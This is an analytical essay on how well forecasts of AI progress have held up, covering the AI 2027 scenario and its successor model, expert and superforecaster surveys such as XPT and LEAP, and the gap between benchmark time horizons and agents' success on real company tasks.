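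$$m = \frac{t_{\text{scenario}}(x) - t_0}{t_{\text{actual}}(x) - t_0}$$

where $t_0$ is the date of publication. OpenAI's valuation reached 500 billion dollars about six months after publication, in October 2025. In the scenario, the leading company got there in June, after two to three months. The multiplier is therefore between 0.33 and 0.5, and the authors' own figure was 0.44.

In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. That figure combines very different results:

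- Scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs, rose slowly. The scenario had the best score going from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The AI Digest's respondents were also too optimistic about this benchmark.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about 20 billion dollars, slightly more than the predicted 18 billion. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra judged that her own forecasts for 2025 had also been too low on revenue, by a lot, and somewhat too high on benchmarks.
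- METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' model that matched the scenario's speed. But the authors had published a graph with a wrongly drawn curve, and compared with that curve, the pace was only 0.66.

The same measurements therefore support both "on schedule" and "a third too slow". The 1.04 figure is the better test of the model, but a strict grader would use 0.66, because readers could have acted only on the published curve.

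The overall figure also depends on how one averages. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, but averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which was mostly on pace. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged 0.53, because

$$\frac{7 \times 1 + 8 \times 0.53}{15} \approx 0.75$$

Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category because they are less uncertain about how much computing power there will be than about what AI will be able to do with it. That is reasonable for a capability forecast, but an electricity company planning for new data centres would care more about the predictions of computing power.

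By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of this rise may be because they had dropped the expired benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had missed badly.

Dividing the scenario's waiting time by the multiplier turns a pace into a date. The table shows this calculation for the scenario's "takeoff", the year in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence.

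| Pace (author's arithmetic) | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in *AI 2027* | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The method assumes the pace stays the same. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the dates for 65% moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Whether the early part of the story comes true is also a weak test of the later part. The blog Second Thoughts argues that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something messier predict much the same events until AI is very powerful. Lifland objects that anyone who looks for useful evidence will find it earlier, although he agrees that it may not be obvious.

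### Who checks the graders

The authors chose the categories and the weights, and had to estimate some of the outcomes themselves. They weren't always lenient, and gave themselves a pace of only 17% for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI software research. They had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the story, so by the end of 2025 they thought it was about where they had originally put it in April. Second Thoughts first took the 17% to mean that uplift was at 17% of the predicted level, and corrected its article after both authors explained the figure. Its stronger complaint was that the overall 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are not direct measures of what AI can do in the real world.

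An earlier outside review was more favorable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found at the end of September 2025 that essentially every prediction for August had come true, about one month late. Five months of predicted events had therefore taken six months, which is about 0.83 times the scenario's pace. However, the review covered predictions that were easy to verify, and some of the scenario's claims were too easy to deserve much credit. For example, *AI 2027* acknowledges that AI companies were already writing specifications of how their models should behave when it was published.

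Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential models of AI progress as hard as outside experts test climate and economic models, by challenging their core assumptions and comparing their predictions with outcomes. In a modest version of this for *AI 2027*, someone outside the project would set the list of predictions and their weights before the next results are known.

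### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* in December 2025. The new one gives dates for a series of milestones, of which four matter most:

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can do all the company's AI research, so human researchers are no longer needed |
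| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work |
| Superintelligence | AI is ahead of the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all mental work |

The model first extends the trend in METR's time horizon to the length the authors guess is enough for an Automated Coder. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, for help from AI in research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. After that, the most important quantity is "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste speeds up research, which in turn improves the AI's taste. But new ideas become harder to find, and experiments need computing power however good the researcher is.

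Whether this feedback leads to an explosion depends on a ratio $b$, which compares the length of each doubling of research speed with the one before it. If the first doubling takes a time $T$, then $n$ doublings take

$$T\,\frac{1-b^n}{1-b}$$

If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months with $b = 0.7$, the median value in the April 2025 model. They take 13 years with $b = 1.2$, the median in the December model when only research taste improves, though growth in computing power would shorten that considerably. In 38% of the simulations, $b$ is below 1, so each doubling is faster than the last. Nobody has measured this ratio directly, but it can determine whether a government could follow the transition or whether it would be over before a budget cycle ends.

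### The criticism of the model's shape

The sharpest criticism of the April 2025 model came from a blogger who writes as titotal, who argued that the assumption that doublings of the time horizon become easier was crucial. The formula above shows why if the horizon replaces research speed. Suppose the next doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then becomes infinite after five years, whether it is a minute or a day today. The effect is strong even for a finite target such as 2,000 hours, about a working year.

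| Horizon today (illustrative arithmetic) | Time to 2,000 hours, constant doubling time | Time to 2,000 hours, each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 101 months | 50 months |
| 1 hour | 66 months | 41 months |

A 60-fold difference in AI's current ability shifts the forecast date by nearly three years on the ordinary trend but by only nine months on the accelerating one. The date from a model like this depends more on the assumed shape of the trend than on how good AI is today.

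Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found real mistakes, and they offered a $500 reward. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, but later added that the corrections might move their median significantly. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges that some of the criticism helped build the next model. Their argument for the line's shape is theoretical. If AI systems ever outperform people on tasks of every length, those systems will have no finite horizon, so the line must eventually shoot upwards.

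The argument is a sound reason to expect the line to curve eventually, but it doesn't show that this will happen within the next few years. With Kokotajlo's settings in the December model, switching to a constant doubling time delayed the forecast date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With the recent doubling time of about four months, the forecast date was 2030. By August 2026 the forecasters acknowledged that they didn't know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and they no longer relied on the time horizon alone.

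*AI 2027* also made forecasts by listing what AI would still lack after mastering a benchmark and estimating how long each gap would take to close. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at guessing what a job requires, so they discover new gaps after closing the old ones. An *AI 2027* author agreed that earlier failures of this kind deserved attention but thought past benchmarks had been more obviously far from the goal.

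### How far the medians have moved

With Lifland's median settings, the change of model in December 2025 moved the date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger version of the Automated Coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of that delay came from reducing the effect of AI on research, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Two more came from including the computing power needed for experiments and assuming slower growth in computing power and staff. Slower progress in the time horizon added only 0.6 years, although The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported Kokotajlo saying at the time that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

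The medians then moved back quickly:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo: Automated Coder | Lifland: Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the spring revision to faster progress in coding, but also to a new guess that an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of one year instead of three. If the horizon doubles every four months, that guess alone moves the forecast date six months earlier.

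The August forecasts put most weight on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles every $D$ months, so the wait from a present uplift $U_0$ to a required uplift $U^*$ is

$$D \log_2 \frac{U^*-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. If the present uplift were 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, the wait would be 13 months. If it were 1.2, the top of the range METR had found in a study that it thought underestimated the effect, the wait would be 33 months. Uplift is closer to what the forecasters want to know than the time horizon is, but it is much harder to measure.

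Medians also don't show how much the forecasters disagree. In August, Kokotajlo was 90% confident that an Automated Coder would exist by April 2030, while Lifland's equivalent date was October 2070, even though they used the same model. Both forecasts assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down.

Less than three months later, forecasts changed again after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Lifland's new date for this milestone is at least two years earlier than the date he gave in August for an easier one. The group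 also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Other measures don't show the same lead. A central run of the old model at the scenario's speed gives an 80% time horizon of about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2026. Even the rough estimate for Claude Fable 5.2, 12 hours, is only a tenth of that.

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. To update it, the group kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, and these gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But so large a surprise is also evidence against the model itself. Suppose that a planner had been 80% sure of the model and thought that, if it was wrong, there was a 30% chance of seeing such an acceleration.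 After seeing it, the planner's confidence in the model should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.04}{0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 35\%$$

The authors looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. Their new dates also rely heavily on a single report about one company, and outsiders can't read all of that report. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks much of the evidence was available months ago and worries that some people who ignored it then are overreacting now.

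## Expert surveys, superforecasters and tournaments

The dates in *AI 2027* and the models that followed it come from a handful of people who forecast AI for a living. Surveys and tournaments collect probabilities from hundreds of people, most of whom have other jobs, so a reader can compare groups instead of individual reputations. Participants have usually underestimated AI progress, but not always, so a planner who raised every panel's forecast would overshoot on some questions.

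### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional superforecasters predict AI scores on the benchmarks MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. AI improved far faster than they expected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that in a follow-up contest about 2023 scores, forecasters' predictions were again too low, and AI experts' predictions were even lower.

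The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), on threats to humanity, required much more work from its participants, who typically put in dozens of hours. It ran from June to October with 169 people. The organisers' *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives 170 people in two equal halves. Everyone first forecast alone, then debated in a team from their own group and then in a mixed team, revising their forecasts along the way. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts. The experts who stayed may also have been unusual, since 51% of the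 experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, according to a commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
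|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities would give odds of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four outcomes resulted from the same improvement in language models. With an average correlation of 0.5, the four questions provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and the odds fall to about 5 to 1.

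Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters seem to have expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known outcomes, but it would be misleading to conclude from this that superforecasters are as good as experts on AI.

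Individual participants did not beat simple rules such as "no change", but the median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat "no change", and none that it beat an extended trend. To see why pooling helps only so far, suppose that each person's error has a part $b$ that everyone shares and a personal part with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared errors are

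$$\text{one person: } b^2 + \sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{average of } n \text{ people: } b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With 169 people, the personal part almost disappears, but $b^2$ stays the same. If everyone underestimates AI for the same reason, recruiting more forecasters doesn't correct that error.

The organisers also hoped to learn whose views on the distant future to trust. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. If people with high estimates had been better short-run forecasters, that would have been a reason to take the risk more seriously, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. So a good record on benchmarks is little help in judging someone's estimate of extinction risk.

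Superforecasters' long-range forecasts were also hard to reconcile. Asked directly, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that AI would transform the economy by 2070, meaning a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. When the organisers put the superforecasters' own forecasts of computing prices and spending into Cotra's Biological Anchors model, the result was about 35%. Someone who distrusts Cotra's model can consistently accept both the low estimate and the forecasts used as inputs. However, some of those inputs were already wrong when the organisers published them, and the actual price of computation was outside the superforecasters' 90% interval.

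### Volunteers who follow AI closely

The AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents to its survey about 2025 mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The respondents were less eminent than the tournament's experts and much more excited about AI, but their median forecasts were mostly good.

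| Benchmark | Score at the time | After o3's early results | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

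On the four benchmarks scored in percent, results averaged between six and seven points above the forecasts, so even this group forecast slightly too low. Cybench accounts for most of that gap. Some respondents thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would invite scrutiny. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced o3 part-way through the survey. Early respondents therefore could not take o3 into account.

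The same people did worse on questions further from benchmarks. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for the risk from models acting autonomously, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone. On weapons, many respondents had argued that models would not invent truly novel threats. Epoch AI agrees with them on that point, but a model could also get the higher rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

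### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its panel, LEAP, around the experts a government would be likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys. The 339 experts who answered at least part of them included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a year of monthly surveys, with extra prizes for accuracy.

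Only about 7% of the experts on the institute's full list took part. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the list but 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 14% of the list but 28% of respondents. Reweighting the answers to correct for these differences barely changed the main results.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | What happened |
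|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score | Summer 2025 | Experts: 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), best score | Late 2025 | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | – | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The best score on FrontierMath was 19% when the panel answered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the panel's medians as a sign that experts expect major progress in AI reasoning. By the time that report appeared in February 2026, the best score had already doubled, and by September it had passed the panel's forecast for 2030. Among the experts, 23% had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030, and their forecast was also about four years late.

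LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the experts' median forecast for 2030 almost immediately. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025, though it may come from a different version of the test, whose problems change over time.

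In spring 2026 the median expert in LEAP gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050. The headline year of 2050 is therefore conditional, as the Forecasting Research Institute states. The unconditional chance by 2050 is only $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$, around 2057 based on the experts' figures (their conditional forecast was 75% by 2065). This date is approximate because it combines medians from different questions, but the shift of about seven years is larger than the three-year gap between experts and superforecasters, whose conditional median was 2047.

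### A vote share reported as a probability

The institute misreported what LEAP's most widely quoted number meant. In the first survey, panellists read three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days and outperforms any human software engineer. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. It had actually asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario fitted best.

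These are different quantities. Let $p$ be the chance that the rapid scenario comes true, $a$ the share of panellists who would choose it if it did, and $b$ the share who would choose it even if it did not. The expected vote share is

$$v = p\,a + (1-p)\,b \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{v-b}{a-b}$$

With $v = 23\%$, $p$ is also 23% only in special cases, such as when the panel always agrees on what happened. If 60% of the panel would recognise the rapid scenario if it happened and 20% would choose it mistakenly if it didn't, $p$ is 7.5%. If those figures are 70% and zero, $p$ is 33%. The survey didn't measure either percentage, so the published figure can't be converted into a probability.

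Critics raised the problem in comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement. A co-author of the study defended the format on the grounds that a later vote can resolve a question that has no objective answer, which lets the organisers reward accuracy. That is a good reason to ask experts to predict the vote, but not to report their answer as the chance of the scenario happening. In December 2025 the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, but Wladawsky-Berger (2025) was still repeating the "23% chance" that month.

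The first version of the paper described the slow scenario as a plateau near current levels, but in that scenario AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Some critics thought this was far too ambitious for the lowest option, while some respondents thought AI could already do this. A panellist who expected no progress still had to choose "slow", so the 28% for that option is a poor measure of how many experts expected AI to stall.

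### A Millennium Prize problem, expected around 2054

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In December 2024 it surveyed more than 1,000 who had published at leading conferences, and it released the results in 2026. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

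LEAP's experts were closer. In 2025 they gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A straight line between the last two figures passes 50% in about 2038, 16 years before the other survey's median. The gap may be partly because LEAP's question was easier, since it also counted substantial help, and partly because LEAP asked later.

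There is a simple calculation that gives nearly the same numbers for the nearer dates. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one of them by 2025. At a constant rate of one every 25 years, the chance of at least one more solution within $t$ years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-t/25}$$

| Deadline | LEAP's median expert | One solution every 25 years (author's arithmetic) | Log score of LEAP's forecast |
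|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 9% | 2.30 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 19% | 1.61 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 46% | 0.51 |

Nobody knows whether panellists reasoned this way. But for 2027 and 2030, the median expert gave AI about the same chance as the historical record implies for a solution by anyone. That would make sense if AI helped with every solution but did not make solutions more frequent.

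Experts disagreed strongly. A quarter of them gave at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most panellists, gave only 7% by the end of 2027. He explains that he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

AI Impacts' earlier surveys show why such dates shouldn't be treated as precise. Sarma and colleagues note that the median year for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. In the later survey, researchers put the full automation of labour in 2116. Automating labour also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap. Wording can matter even more when probabilities are small. In a public survey connected with the 2022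 tournament, estimates of the risk of extinction were about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages.

Betting markets were also inconclusive. Traders in the play-money market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* put the chance of a score of at least 80% by the end of 2026 at about 57%. In a thinner market, *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score*, traders put the chance of 85% before 2027 at only 27%. The two estimates may come from different dates, but a planner who checked only one market could have concluded that a high score was either more likely than not or unlikely, depending on the market.

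### Which group came closest

Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most over the 18 months to October 2026, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Three of the outcomes so far fall within the intervals in his own formal forecasts. In the other two, AI progress was much faster than he expected.

LEAP's data support part of this ranking. The public's median forecast for AI's score on FrontierMath at the end of 2030 was 50%, and the experts' was 75%. But AI passed both levels more than four years early, so the groups' shared underestimate mattered more than the difference between them. Economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists also gave very similar forecasts, so a ministry can't correct this error by consulting a different profession.

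Neither superforecasters nor experts have been consistently more accurate about AI. The experts were further off in Steinhardt's second contest, and the superforecasters were further off in the 2022 tournament. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than its experts did, and their median forecast for METR's time horizon was slightly higher. They had also revised their views more. On a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, their average forecast for AI in 2040 had risen by 0.39 in nine months, compared with 0.20 for the experts. Discounting superforecasters because of their 2022 results may therefore correct for a difference that no longer exists.

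### Why panels ran low

A forecaster who knows little about a question usually starts from how often similar things have happened. This works well in geopolitics, where most wars and coups that people worry about don't happen in a given year. For AI, forecasters often choose a comparison that changes too slowly. One LEAP expert wrote that "radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years". That is reasonable for hospitals or tax offices, but not for a benchmark score, which can change as soon as a company releases a new model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland starts by breaking a question into its elements, which helps a forecaster see exactly what would count but doesn't supply a better comparison.

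Outdated starting figures explain a surprising amount. The AI Digest's respondents saw a figure of 4.7 billion dollars for the leading companies' annualised revenue, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about 6.4 billion. Their median of 16 billion therefore implied 3.4-fold growth, and actual growth, to 30.4 billion, was 4.75-fold. The whole miss splits into two nearly equal factors:

$$\frac{30.4}{16} = 1.9 \approx \underbrace{1.36}_{\text{outdated start}} \times \underbrace{1.40}_{\text{growth too low}}$$

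For LEAP's question about AI at work, panellists saw an estimate that generative AI assisted with 2% of American work hours. Most expected about 4% at the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. But a later version of the research behind the 2% estimate put the November 2024 figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Going by that midpoint, the share had already passed their forecast when they made it, and it then rose by only about 40%, whereas they had expected it to double. The forecasters were therefore too low about the level but probably too high about the growth. Someone who looked only at the miss would have concluded that adoption had grown faster than expected.

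Another mistake is to think in percentage points when scores are low. A commenter on the institute's post about LiveCodeBench Pro pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems and each of the four best models had solved one, or 7%. The median forecast for 2026 was equivalent to solving two. GPT-5.2 solved five. In log-odds, going from one to two is already a sizeable increase of about 0.8. Going from one to five is an increase of about 1.9, which is large but not absurd in a field where scores often rise that much in a year. The four models had also solved three different problems between them, so several were already solvable with current methods. But with so few problems, luck matters, and a score of five in 15 has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

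FrontierMath fits this explanation less well. Its best score had risen from 2% at the end of 2024 to 19% by the summer of 2025. Even a straight line in percentage points would have reached around 80% by the end of 2027, far above the median forecast of 55%, so the experts must have expected a slowdown on either scale. Those who remembered o3's early score of 24% had some reason to expect one, because the best score hadn't risen above that in the first half of 2025.

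Lack of time does not seem to fully explain why forecasters underestimated AI progress. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey of five or six questions, or about eight minutes per question, including writing down their reasons. But participants in the 2022 tournament worked for dozens of hours and still underestimated progress, and LEAP's superforecasters spent about twice as long as its experts and at first expected slightly less progress. More time probably helps people find a current starting figure, but it does little for those who are using the wrong comparison.

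### Where forecasters expected too much

The AI Digest respondents whose forecasts were too low for hacking and revenue were too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. Many had argued that companies trained their models for the test and that reasoning models suited it. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that the best score stopped at 80.9%. Respondents also overestimated public concern about technology. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also be too high.

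A uniform correction would therefore be risky. Suppose that a planner had learned from the 2022 tournament that panels run low, and had raised each of the AI Digest's medians by 0.5 in log-odds:

| Benchmark (author's arithmetic) | Original forecast | Raised forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 73% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 71% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 92% | 80.9% |
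| FrontierMath | 40% | 52% | 40.7% |

The correction reduces the average miss from 10 points to 8, but it makes the forecasts for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified less accurate. LEAP's FrontierMath forecast, however, needed a far larger correction. It is safer to compare each median with the measured trend and ask why the panel departed from it.

The AI Digest survey's good results on FrontierMath and RE-Bench also count against the idea that people can't foresee AI progress at all. The results were good partly because the survey covered a single year, while many of LEAP's questions look several years ahead. Enthusiasts also tend to look accurate in a year when AI improves quickly. But enthusiasm doesn't explain everything, because Epoch AI found that respondents who expected machines to surpass all human workers only after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though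 the difference could be due to chance.

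## Whether benchmark forecasts predict practical use

Forecasters can predict a benchmark score almost exactly, as the AI Digest's respondents did with FrontierMath, and still tell a planner little about what AI will do in an office or a laboratory. Unlike most work, benchmark tasks are usually clear, self-contained and easy to mark. Until September 2026 the public had hardly any data on how often AI agents succeed at ordinary work of a given length. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published some from their own companies, and in November the technology writer Ramez Naam used it to make the strongest data-based sceptical case so far.

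### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that AI agents' success rate on real tasks falls below 80% once the tasks would take a human more than about 16 minutes at OpenAI or nine minutes at Google. OpenAI's own data give a lower figure, which he raised because some requests may have been ambiguous or impossible and some of the agents' tools may have been faulty. Time horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are much longer, at roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times his figure) and six hours for Google (41 times). Compared with his estimates of real use, the forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high.

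Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would suggest. For a forecaster, this growth matters more than the gap's size. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, performance on real work would lag the benchmarks by about 22 months, assuming one doubling every 4.3 months. If the gap keeps widening, forecasters can't use the benchmark trend to predict when AI will reach a given horizon on real work.

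### How the companies measured success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted in September, covers January to July. The company sorted its researchers' requests to AI agents by how long a person would have needed, and an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. The analysis left out requests with uncertain outcomes. A task could count as successful even if people had helped, and they had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

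OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finish tasks by themselves. Between March and October, the share they finished rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its newest model, has a similar chart, but Naam points out that it covers only one period. Nobody outside Google can therefore tell how fast its figure is growing.

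The biggest doubt about the comparison is whose working time each estimate uses. METR measures skilled people who are new to a project. Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the field well may be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as two hours could therefore take an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes. The table shows how much of the gap remains if the companies' estimates reflect an insider's speed.

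| Author's arithmetic from Naam's figures | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Real tasks at 80% success | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Benchmark-based estimate | 8.8 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Gap | 33-fold | 41-fold |
| Gap if insiders are ten times faster | 3.3-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Remaining lag, doubling every 4.3 months | 7 months | 9 months |

Ten is the top of the estimated range, so the true lag is probably longer than these seven to nine months but shorter than the full two years. Naam is right that the difference in expertise can't explain everything.

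Impossible requests also shorten the measured 80% horizon. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. When success falls as gently with task length as it did at OpenAI in October, this cuts the measured horizon by about two-thirds. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, and he reports that his conclusions hardly depend on its size. But a planner may want to keep the effect, because ministries and companies also give unclear instructions, and an agent that can't cope with them is less useful there.

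Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and the success rate depends heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run and, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, at 72% of technical questions. They succeeded at only 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing models, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. Suppose a team requests only monitoring and code for those systems. If monitoring grows from a fifth of its requests to half, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 52% with no improvement in AI. The rate can also fail to rise when agents improve, if people respond by giving them harder work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that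 changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise.

### Fast and slow progress in the same data

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of Naam's claim about growth. METR's success curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the steepness, so success rates at two task lengths are enough to fit it. The table uses typical task lengths of about three and six hours (2.8 and 5.7) for the two groups.

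| Author's arithmetic | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

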